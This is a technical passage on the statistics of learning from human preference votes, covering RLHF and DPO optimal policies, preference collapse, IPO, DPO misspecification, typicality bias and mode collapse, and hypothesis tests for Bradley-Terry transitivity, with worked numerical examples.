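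Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, so their argument doesn't depend on how people choose. But the Boltzmann model can give the "evidence" a literal meaning. Suppose we draw replies from the reference model and keep only those that an annotator prefers to a fixed rival with score t. The kept replies follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(y|x) σ(s(x,y) − t). When the rival is very good, σ(s − t) is close to exp(s − t), and the distribution approaches π* with β = 1. With a rival that scores 5, the three replies have probabilities of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18, compared with 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18 in the table. Requiring k independent wins gives β = 1/k. On this interpretation, β = 0.1 corresponds to keeping only replies that beat an excellent rival ten times in a row, which is far more evidence than most datasets contain.

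The Bayesian reading does not establish that developers should want a posterior. If one answer is best, there is little reason to give any other, and a developer who wants varied answers could reward variety directly. The argument for staying near the prior is stronger when the reward is unreliable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. The account also does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training in one well-known set of experiments.

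### Matching people's choices

One might expect a chatbot trained on votes to give each reply as often as people would choose it. Standard RLHF does not do this, even with a perfect reward model. If a share P of people prefer a to b, the odds of a over b in the trained policy are

(π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)) × (P/(1 − P))^(1/β).

Suppose P is 0.7 and the reference model gives *a* and *b* equal probability. The policy then produces *a* 84% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the policy's probability of *a* equals P, but only because the reference model gives both options equal probability. If the reference model instead makes *b* nine times as likely as *a*, the policy at β = 1 produces *a* 21% of the time.

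In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's choice almost vanishes. They show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same general family does not remove the bias, and neither does stopping training early, because the target itself is biased.

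They then ask which penalty would make the best policy equal to exp(s)/Σ exp(s), the reward model's own choice probabilities. (This is also the annotators' implicit preference distribution p*.) Let R(π) be a bonus that depends only on a reply's probability. Maximising Σ π(s + R(π)), with the probabilities adding up to one, requires s + R(π) + πR′(π) to be the same for every reply. The target has s = log π + constant, so

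d(πR)/dπ = −log π + constant.

Integrating gives R(π) = −log π, plus terms that do not affect the answer. The expected value of −log π is the entropy, so the optimal policy maximises expected score plus entropy. On a finite set of options, this is ordinary RLHF with β = 1 and a uniform reference model.

For text, a uniform reference over all strings would reward gibberish, so Xiao and colleagues restrict the matching to replies that resemble natural language. They fine-tuned two models this way and measured the KL divergence between each one and its reward model. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%). The lower divergence means the chatbots match their reward models more closely, but it doesn't measure how well the reward models match people's preferences. The reward models' probabilities over all sensible replies are also extrapolated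 from pairs using Luce's axiom, so the near-copy problem applies here too.

Whether matching is a good aim depends on what the votes are about. The DPO paper (Rafailov et al.) observes that when half of people believe a misconception, nobody wants a chatbot to assert it half the time. Matching makes more sense for matters of taste, where a 70–30 split may come from different people who each know what they like.

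An entropy bonus can also make training unstable. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, adjusted for reply length, when training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. At the learning rate that suited ordinary RLHF, all three models over-optimised, meaning they learned to exploit the reward model. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved steadily, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at every setting they tried and never beat its starting point, while ordinary RLHF remained stable.

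Their explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus grows whenever the policy gives a reply to which it assigns low probability, regardless of how likely that reply is under the reference model, so nothing pulls the policy back. The evidence is limited to one task, one training run per setting and an AI judge, and they did not test the restricted version that Xiao and colleagues used. Still, it suggests that matching has a real drawback, because the reference model introduces a bias but also keeps the policy among replies that the reward model can score accurately.

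Çağatan and Akgün also derive SimPO, a popular method, from the same entropy objective. They apply the rearrangement that gives DPO, then add a length adjustment and a fixed margin between chosen and rejected replies. SimPO performs well, but it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy does not keep generating new replies on which the reward could be wrong.

### Unanimous votes

The logistic curve reaches 1 only at infinity, so if everyone prefers a to b, the fitted reward gap is infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the DPO policy then gives b a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Votes are usually unanimous because most datasets record only one per pair. Even ten votes out of ten are weak evidence that people always prefer a reply, since one they prefer 80% of the time will win all ten about 11% of the time.

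A separate reward model offers some protection because developers usually stop training it while its reward gaps are still finite, and the KL penalty can then limit the policy. In DPO, the policy is the reward model, so the loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) was designed to avoid this kind of overfitting. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the general objective behind it, which is to maximise the average of some increasing function Ψ of the probability that a reply beats a rival, minus β times the KL divergence. If Ψ is the log-odds and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, this objective gives RLHF and DPO. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The closed form still applies, with a reply's average win rate as its score, so IPO needs no Boltzmann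 model of the annotator. However, the score depends on which rivals the developers sample.

For each recorded vote, IPO uses least squares to fit the difference between the two replies' log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), to a target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, if a reply wins seven votes in ten, DPO multiplies its odds by about 4,800 and IPO by 7.4. If it wins all ten, the factor is infinite under DPO and 148 under IPO.

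IPO can still fail when the dataset is fixed. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three replies, only two of which are compared in the data. The loss determines only the ratio of those two replies' probabilities, so a policy can minimise it while putting almost all its probability on the third, even if the reference model almost never gives that reply. The penalty in the original objective would have prevented this, but the training loss is computed only on replies in the dataset.

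### When the premises of DPO fail

Research in 2025 and 2026 distinguishes two reasons why DPO may not produce the derived policy. The language model may be unable to represent that policy, or people's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study limited language models trained on unlimited votes from annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Such a language model can express only a small part of all possible rewards as log-ratios. DPO picks the expressible reward that best predicts the votes, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the result can depend on which comparisons the developers collected.

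In their example, three replies have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, starting from θ = 0. It can raise the first reply's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the votes compare the first reply with the third, DPO fits the reward gap between those two by setting θ to about 1/β. At β = 10, the best reply's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with the correct reward would lower θ instead and raise the average to about 1.02. DPO would also lower θ if the data contained equal numbers of each comparison. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding extra adjustable terms to the DPO loss, which improved agreement with held-out human preferences in their experiments.

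A larger network can reduce this problem, but it cannot help when no reward fits the votes. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure that failure with triangle-curl. For three replies a, b and c to one prompt, they add the log-odds that a beats b, that b beats c and that c beats a. The sum is zero for every triple exactly when people follow the Bradley-Terry model. This condition is the chain rule for odds in logarithmic form. Triangle-curl is the average square of the sum. Wills and colleagues prove that it limits how well DPO can predict votes, whatever the network's capacity.

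Suppose 70% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 70% prefer c to a. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 2.54, but under a Boltzmann model they must sum to zero. The best-fitting reward scores all three equally and predicts a 50% chance for each choice, while a model without this restriction would be right 70% of the time. The sum can be even larger when people's choices follow a consistent ranking. In the corrected-typo example, people prefer A⁺ to A 95% of the time and to B 57% of the time, and are evenly split between A and B, so the sum is 2.66.

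These results do not make RLHF the safer choice in general. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the policy is limited and the reward model is not. DPO has the advantage in the reverse case, and either can do better when both are limited. Even without these limits, RLHF can learn from fewer votes than DPO if only a few features affect the reward. With n votes and k relevant features out of d, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can achieve (k log d)/n. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the second expression is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants.

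### Using a DPO-trained model as a reward model

Since DPO fits a reward, developers could use a DPO-trained model to score new replies. In theory, its log-ratio reward is as good as the score from a separate reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss, then compared them. The separate reward model computed its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply.

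A controlled test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with four replies that agreed and four that disagreed. Separate reward models and log-ratio rewards both learned to rank agreement higher, with perfect accuracy on new prompts. On paraphrased replies, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the log-ratio rewards were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had raised the log-ratio rewards of disagreeing paraphrases relative to agreeing ones.

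Razin and colleagues trace this to how the rewards change during training. An update to a separate reward model raises the score of any reply whose internal representation resembles that of the chosen reply. An update to the log-ratio reward instead changes the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probabilities of tokens in the chosen reply can lower those of other tokens that would fit in the same places, including tokens in a paraphrase. They prove that when replies are one token long and internal representations are fixed, the log-ratio reward never does better than chance on tokens absent from the training data.

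The difference was smaller in realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat, log-ratio rewards were less accurate than separate reward models on new replies of the same kind, and on paraphrases and translations. They were at least as accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so the weakness is specific to wording.

One rival explanation is that a DPO-trained model has to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this on a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The log-ratio reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the separate reward model, even though the language model could not produce any correct routes. A log-ratio reward can thus recognise answers that its model cannot write.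 Before using it to measure what people value, though, researchers should check that it gives similar results when replies are paraphrased.

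## Checking whether people write and choose by the same reward

We can infer one reward from a language model's probabilities and another from people's votes between replies. Proofs often assume that the two are the same. This assumption is testable because it implies a prediction that doesn't follow from the model of text or the model of choices alone.

### What a shared reward predicts

Suppose one reward r governs both activities, with rationality λ_w when people write and λ_c when they choose. If they write y with probability p_w(y|x), then log p_w(a|x) − log p_w(b|x) is λ_w times the reward gap between a and b. The log-odds of picking a over b are λ_c times the same gap. Eliminating the gap gives

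odds(a over b) = (p_w(a|x) / p_w(b|x))^κ, where κ = λ_c/λ_w.

This can be tested directly with a question that has short answers. Suppose 60% of people write answer A, 30% write B and 10% write C. If people offered A and B pick A 80% of the time, their odds of choosing A are 4 to 1. The writing odds are 2 to 1, and 4 = 2², so κ = 2. People offered B and C should then pick B with odds of 3² = 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If they pick B only 70% of the time, no single reward with a constant κ fits both their writing and their choices.

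The costly-information account predicts that this test can fail when writers have habits of phrasing, because habitual answers will appear in their text more often than we would expect from their choices.

Nobody can count how often people write each possible long reply, so researchers use a language model's probabilities in place of p_w. A test may then fail because those probabilities are inaccurate, even if the hypothesis is true.

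### From choices to a distribution

Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if an annotator follows Luce's axiom with implicit preference distribution p*, and every pair of replies has some chance of appearing in the data, then the best-fitting reward is log p* plus a constant. This is the earlier result about fitted scores, with log p* in place of λr. In a simulation, a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons of points on a line recovered the two-peaked distribution that had generated the choices.

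The shared-reward hypothesis can now be written as p* ∝ p_w^κ. At κ = 1, people choose by exactly the distribution they write from.

A second theorem covers annotators who score a reply by f(y) log p*(y) + g(y), where f is positive. If the language model is trained with the same f and g, the best model is p*. The best model's scores can differ from the annotator's only by a constant C, so its probabilities are p*(y) exp(C/f(y)), which sum to one only if C is zero.

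Luce's axiom with p* is the case f = 1 and g = 0. DPO's loss scores a reply by β log π − β log π_ref, which is the case f = β and g = −β log π_ref. If annotators also judge replies relative to the reference model, perhaps because they reward improvements and take basic fluency for granted, DPO recovers p* exactly. If they follow the simpler rule, DPO converges to

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) p*(y|x)^(1/β).

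Both cases are consistent with the same votes. In the earlier example, where 70% of people pick a over b but the reference model strongly favours b, the probability of a under DPO at β = 1 is 21%. This matches the annotators' p* under the relative rule, but under the simpler rule p* puts a at 70%, so DPO has not recovered it. Anyone proving that a method "recovers the preference distribution" therefore has to state which rule connects that distribution to the votes.

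### When training only sharpens the reference model

Suppose people choose by the distribution they write from, and the reference model imitates their writing perfectly. Then p* = π_ref, and the DPO formula becomes the one for training on a language model's own log-probability,

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 0.5, the exponent is 3. Cubing probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.89, 0.11 and 0.00.

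| Reply | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.9995 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.000000003 |

In this case the votes add no information about which replies are good. Training makes common replies more common, and a developer could get the same distribution by raising the reference model's probability for each whole reply to a power. Lowering a chatbot's temperature usually gives a different result because it applies the power to each token separately. In the film example, cubing the probabilities of whole replies raises "very good" from 0.53 to 0.91, while cubing the token probabilities raises it only to 0.78.

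For other values of κ, the exponent is 1 + κ/β. This gives another check for a model that has already had preference training: for replies to the same prompt, a plot of log(π/π_ref) against log π_ref should be a straight line with slope κ/β. Scatter around the line would mean that the votes, or errors in training, contributed something besides sharpening.

### Why string probability favours short replies

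Whole-reply probability varies with length in an unexpected way, which Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrate with simulated annotators. They trained one language model on all the sentences under 50 tokens in a standard collection, a second on only those of up to 20 tokens, and a third on only those of 30 to 50 tokens. Each model then served as an annotator's p*, and the annotators compared sentences sampled from the first model. The table gives the average probability of preferring a sentence of up to 20 tokens to one of 30 or more.

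| Annotator's distribution | Luce's rule | Luce's rule with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 99% | 36% |
| Short sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Long sentences | 97% | 5% |

Under Luce's rule, an annotator built from a model that almost never writes short sentences prefers them to long ones 97% of the time, because there are far more long sentences than short ones. Suppose the model gives short sentences a total probability of one in a million, and about 20 tokens are plausible at each position. Then there are about 20^15 plausible sentences of 15 tokens and 20^40 of 40 tokens, so each short sentence has a probability of about 10^−26 and each long one about 10^−52. Any particular short sentence is therefore far more probable than any particular long one, even though the model will almost certainly write a long sentence.

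Length normalisation replaces a sentence's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, p*(y)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. An extra token of average probability then does not change the score, and the annotator prefers long sentences, as expected.

The experiment involved no human annotators, so it shows only what the formula implies. Under the formula, someone who writes long answers would pick short ones almost every time, which is hard to believe of people. Dumoulin and colleagues add that real feedback datasets tend to show a slight preference for longer replies. Log-probability used as a reward is likely to favour short text whatever the writers value, as it did in the *Beyond Imitation* experiments.

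With length normalisation, the model describes choices better, but writing and choosing no longer follow the same reward. The choice log-odds depend on the average log-probability per token, while the writing odds still depend on the total. The normalised reward also fails as a model of writing. If the tokens of a sensible 50-token string have a typical probability of 1/20, and those of a random string one in a million, the Boltzmann formula gives the sensible string 50,000 times the weight of the random one. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, random strings outnumber sensible ones by about 10^159 to 1, so nearly all the probability goes to gibberish. People could still write from p* and choose by its per-token average. The second theorem would then recover p* from their votes, even though they wrote and chose by different rewards.

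### Annotators' preference for familiar text

A weaker claim is that probability is one part of what people choose by. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. They model the annotator's reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

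where r_true is the reply's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε(x) is noise that cancels between replies to the same prompt. With a constant r_true and λ = 1, α plays the role of κ.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then fitted a logistic model to predict which reply was rated more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token under a base model (one without preference training). The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs, adjusted statistically for correctness, and gave estimates of 0.46 to 0.49.

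On the matched pairs, a reply one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being judged more helpful. This is good evidence that typicality predicts ratings, but equally correct replies can differ in clarity or organisation. If clear writing is also more predictable, part of α may reflect annotators' justified preference for clarity.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred reply was more probable in about 52% to 62% of pairs. These comparisons did not hold quality fixed, and one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

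Substituting their reward into the formula for the RLHF policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x))/β) = π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x,y)/β).

Among equally useful replies, only the first factor matters, so any positive α sharpens the reference model's distribution. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 2.14, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. This could explain part of mode collapse, in which a trained chatbot gives nearly the same reply every time, such as the same joke about coffee. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more votes would not help, because even a perfectly estimated reward includes the bias.

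However, the regression that estimated α used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If the bias depends on the average, the exponent for replies of equal length is 1 + α/(β|y|). At β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, that is 2.14 for five-token replies and 1.03 for 200-token replies, instead of 6.7 for both. The measured bias could therefore strongly sharpen answers to "Name a US state" while barely affecting the choice between two long stories.

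The same calculation rules out p* = π_ref for these annotators. An odds ratio of 1.42 with α = 0.57 implies that one standard deviation is about 0.62 in log-probability per token. Two 100-token replies that are one standard deviation apart therefore differ by about 62 in total log-probability. If p* = π_ref, the odds of choosing the more probable reply would be about e^62, but the observed odds were 1.42. This corresponds to a κ of about 0.006 for whole replies.

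Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12). The method's success is only weak evidence for typicality bias, because their explanation of why it works applies to a collapsed model whatever caused the collapse.

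Models also don't always collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that output is sometimes more varied than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much diversity.

### Probability and quality in trained models

If annotators prefer probable text, one might expect a chatbot's most probable outputs to be its best. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, show that the reverse can hold when comparing large collections of replies. Taking logarithms of the RLHF policy, with the prompt omitted, gives

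log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + s(y)/β − log Z.

Now average both sides over many replies sampled from π. The average of log π(y) settles near −H(π), the negative of the policy's entropy, so

average score ≈ β(log Z − H(π)) − β × average log π_ref.

At β = 0.1, a collection of replies whose average log-probability under the reference model is 10 lower must have an average score about 1 higher. With N replies, the chance that the average of log π(y) differs from its expected value by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log π(y).

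To test this, they used a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B and the reward and reference models from its training. They generated 2,000 replies under each of 25 sampling settings and resampled these to form larger collections. Average log-probability and average score had a correlation of −0.93 across collections, but the rank correlation across individual replies was +0.38. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes direction when data are grouped.

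If replies are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, averaging two quantities over groups of replies does not change their correlation, so grouping alone cannot reverse its sign. The reversal must come from differences between sampling settings, which matter more here than the theorem implies. Higher temperatures gave less probable text with higher scores. The correlation of −0.93 is therefore useful for choosing a temperature, but it is not evidence that people dislike probable replies.

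The individual correlation is more relevant to a shared reward, and at +0.38 it has the same sign as typicality bias would predict. It is weak evidence about people because a reward model supplied the scores and the replies answered different prompts. The two results are also algebraically compatible. If the score includes Zhang and colleagues' bias term, then in the equation above, a rise of 1 in average log-probability lowers the average score by β and average true usefulness by β + α.

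Human judgements of quality pose a harder problem for a shared reward. Earlier studies reviewed by Tan and colleagues found that judged quality rises with a text's probability up to a point and then falls. One of those studies puts the turning point near the entropy of human writing, which is roughly the negative log-probability of ordinary text. The shared-reward equation allows no turning point, because for any positive κ it implies that people prefer the more probable of two replies, even when both are already extremely probable.

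A Boltzmann writer rarely produces the single most probable text, because there are so many less probable ones. But she should choose it when shown it alongside others, and readers often don't. A defender of the model could reply that language models overestimate the probability of some dull or repetitive text that people hardly ever write. That is plausible, and checking it would require prompts with answers short enough that we can count how often people write each one.

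AI models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can compute a model's writing probabilities and also ask it to judge text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges. One reward could still fit both the writing and the choices if post-training raised λ_w and left λ_c unchanged, but the model cannot be choosing by its own writing distribution both before and after post-training.

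### Treating votes as evidence about a target model

A theorist can avoid these difficulties by giving up the claim that p* is what people write. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, assume instead that votes reflect the probabilities of an ideal chatbot, which developers want to build. The fuller version of this work, *Beyond RLHF* (2025), assumes that

p(a beats b) = π_target(a|x)^λ / (π_target(a|x)^λ + π_target(b|x)^λ).

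This is a Boltzmann model whose reward is log π_target. (The paper writes γ for λ.) Alignment then becomes the statistical problem of estimating an unknown distribution from comparisons. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) instead targets the distribution of preferred replies.

*Beyond RLHF* defends the assumption in two steps. First, the Bradley-Terry form is conventional. It rules out cyclic preferences, but a more general model could replace it. Second, the link to a target model makes it possible to prove that a method learns the right thing. Earlier theorems show that RLHF approaches the best solution of its own objective. The paper calls this result a tautology because nobody had justified the objective.

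The second point is a fair criticism of earlier theory, but it shows that the assumption is useful, not that it is true. The assumption has odd consequences for paraphrases. Suppose the ideal chatbot spreads its more common answer over 60 wordings, as in the earlier example. Annotators at λ = 1 who compare one wording of each answer must then pick the less common answer 98% of the time. Reducing λ to 0.1 lowers this to 59%, so they would still pick the wrong answer more often than not.

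The framework does correct the sharpening problem. One of its three methods minimises KL(π ‖ π_target), called the reverse KL. This amounts to maximising the expected value of log π_target plus the entropy of π, as in the earlier method for matching people's choices. Since a reward model s fitted to the votes estimates λ log π_target up to a constant, the method maximises

expected s + λH(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

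which is RLHF with an entropy bonus. Substituting s = λ log π_target gives the best policy,

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β+λ)) π_target(y|x)^(λ/(β+λ)).

The exponents add up to one, so training leaves the reference model unchanged if it already equals the target. Ordinary RLHF would sharpen it instead. Dumoulin and colleagues had earlier obtained the same kind of weighted average by modifying DPO's scoring rule.

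The other two methods fit the policy by maximum likelihood, either to the votes directly or to the choice probabilities that a reward model predicts. For all three, *Beyond RLHF* proves that KL(π_target ‖ π) falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of votes. When the policy is fit directly to the votes, maximum likelihood gets the choice probabilities nearly right, and inverting the logistic curve turns these into estimates of log-probability ratios. A coverage condition ensures that estimates that are accurate for the replies people voted on are also accurate for the replies the target would give. KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the remaining error, so it falls as 1/n instead of the slower 1/√n.

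The proofs assume that the target belongs to a finite set of candidate models, that λ is known, and that β is zero. They also require every candidate's log-probability for a reply to stay within a distance R of its average over the sampled replies. The constants grow exponentially with R, and the direct method's bound includes a factor of about 2e^(8R). If two replies have log-probabilities that differ by 62, as in the HelpSteer calculation, R must be at least 31 and this factor exceeds 10^107. The theorem therefore establishes the rate but gives no practical estimate of how many votes are enough.

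The bound for the reverse-KL method has a weaker coverage requirement, because that method uses the compared replies only to fit the reward model. *Beyond RLHF* presents this as theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. But a smaller upper bound on one method's error does not prove that its error is smaller.

The experiments compared each method with the existing method most similar to it. One of these existing methods, REBEL, uses least squares to fit a policy's log-ratios to differences in reward. The summary columns give the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The chat column gives length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark for an 8-billion-parameter model.

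| Existing method → new method | Summaries, 2.8B | Summaries, 6.9B | Chat, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO → direct likelihood | 47.3 → 49.1 | 55.6 → 59.0 | 44.7 → 53.2 |
| REBEL → distillation from a reward model | 71.0 → 73.8 | 82.5 → 83.9 | 52.0 → 54.5 |
| RLHF → reverse KL | 72.0 → 73.0 | 82.0 → 84.0 | not tested |

The new methods do better throughout, although most of the gains on summaries are small for a test of 600 examples. The largest gain is the direct method's over DPO in chat, but the two scored much closer on the other two chat benchmarks, at 45.1 against 46.5 and 8.32 against 8.30. They also used different learning rates, so the objective may not account for the whole difference.

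These results are evidence for the training methods more than for the assumption about votes. The direct method used λ = 0.01 for summaries and 0.005 for chat. Values this small keep the predicted votes moderate when the log-probabilities of whole replies differ by dozens. But if taken literally, λ = 0.01 and a 70–30 split in votes imply that the target model prefers the winning reply by odds of (7/3)^100, or about 10^37 to 1, so it would almost never give the less popular reply. At λ = 1, the same split implies that the target gives the less popular reply 30% of the time when choosing between the two.

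## Testing the model on human choices

Most methods that learn from votes use the Boltzmann formula to turn those votes into rewards. People's votes can contradict the formula, so researchers can test it.

### Designing a test

The simplest test is to ask one annotator about the same pair more than once. If she picks a over b with probability 0.7 each time, she should give the same answer twice only 58% of the time. If she repeats herself 95% of the time while the annotators as a group split 70–30, then 0.7 is the share of annotators who prefer a, not the probability that she picks it.

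Repeated votes on a single pair of replies cannot contradict the formula. To test it, researchers can check whether the odds among three replies follow the multiplication rule, or compare how people choose between the same two replies when they are offered alone and in a longer list.

A likelihood-ratio test quantifies either check. The researcher fits the Boltzmann model and a more flexible model that contains it as a special case, then doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the Boltzmann model is right and there are many votes, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. Suppose 100 people vote on each of three pairs, and 70 prefer a to b, 70 prefer b to c and 70 prefer a to c. The best Boltzmann fit predicts 64, 64 and 76. A model with a free probability for each pair has one more parameter and fits exactly. The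 statistic is 5.1, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so the test rejects the Boltzmann model. With the same shares but 50 votes per pair, the statistic is 2.5 and the test does not reject the model.

The conclusion to draw from rejecting the Boltzmann model depends on the more general model it is compared with. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one score per option but learns the curve that turns score differences into probabilities, so a better fit would count against the logistic shape only. Its real data come from football, baseball and tennis. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) splits the log-odds of every pair into a difference of scores and a cyclic remainder. For ten options, this gives 9 free scores and 36 free cyclic terms. Any cyclic remainder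 counts against every model with a single score per option.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

Preference datasets usually record one vote per pair. Three replies with one vote on each pair have eight possible results. Six are rankings, which a Boltzmann model fits perfectly if its reward gaps are large enough, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is zero. The other two are cycles. The model fits a cycle best by giving each vote a probability of one half, which makes the statistic 2 log 8, or 4.16.

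That is above the cutoff, but it means very little. An annotator who finds the three replies equally good fits the model exactly and produces a cycle a quarter of the time. One who prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.7 each, and a to c with the 0.84 that the model requires, produces a cycle 15% of the time.

No statistic can detect every violation of the Boltzmann model in a dataset with one label per pair. For example, one population might follow the model, while in another, a single random draw from the same probabilities has permanently fixed which option everyone chooses in each pair. The second population violates the model badly and has many real preference cycles, yet datasets with one label per pair look the same for both. A second vote on each pair would distinguish them, because votes on the same pair always agree in the second population.

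*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) gives a test that needs at least two votes per pair, because it estimates squared choice probabilities. With n options and k votes on every pair, the smallest average deviation from the model that any test can reliably detect is of order (nk)^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, with two votes per pair this is 0.07 for 100 options and 0.41 for three. Three options would need about 67 votes per pair to reach 0.07. Few prompts in a preference dataset have 100 replies, so in practice researchers need many votes per pair.

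One label per pair is still enough to test for a specific suspected violation of the Boltzmann model. Under the model, the cycle "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a" is exactly as likely as its reverse, because the odds of a beating c equal the odds of a beating b times the odds of b beating c. A researcher can choose in advance which direction she expects to be more common, then count both kinds of cycle over many prompts. In the corrected-typo example, the cycle "A⁺ beats A, A beats B, B beats A⁺" occurs in 20% of triples, and its reverse occurs in 1.4%. A few hundred triples would be plenty to detect this difference, but most datasets don't have the three replies per prompt that the test needs.

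### Testing for a consistent order

A test that assumes weak stochastic transitivity as its null hypothesis may find no violation because it has too little data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead uses the null hypothesis that transitivity fails, so a rejection is positive evidence that the options have a consistent order.

Three options can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the test sums 2n · KL(share ‖ ½) over the pairs whose majority goes against it, where n is the number of votes on the pair and the KL divergence measures how far the vote is from an even split. The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, minimized over all triples. The order passes at the 5% level if this statistic exceeds 4.23. Toyoda proves that the worst-case false positive rate does not rise with the number of options, because every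 triple has to pass.

With one label per pair, the test statistic can't exceed 2 log 2, or 1.39, which is well below the cutoff of 4.23. Three unanimous votes per pair give 4.16 and four give 5.55, so passing requires at least four. Even four are too few to trust, because the cutoff assumes a large sample. If two of the pairs are really even and the third closes a cycle every time, the test will wrongly find an order 12% of the time with four votes per pair. For three replies with 70–30 splits, an even chance of passing requires roughly 26 votes per pair, and with 55–45 splits it requires about 420.

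Passing is also weak support for a reward model, because weak transitivity requires much less than the Boltzmann model does.

### Gambles, pens and cameras

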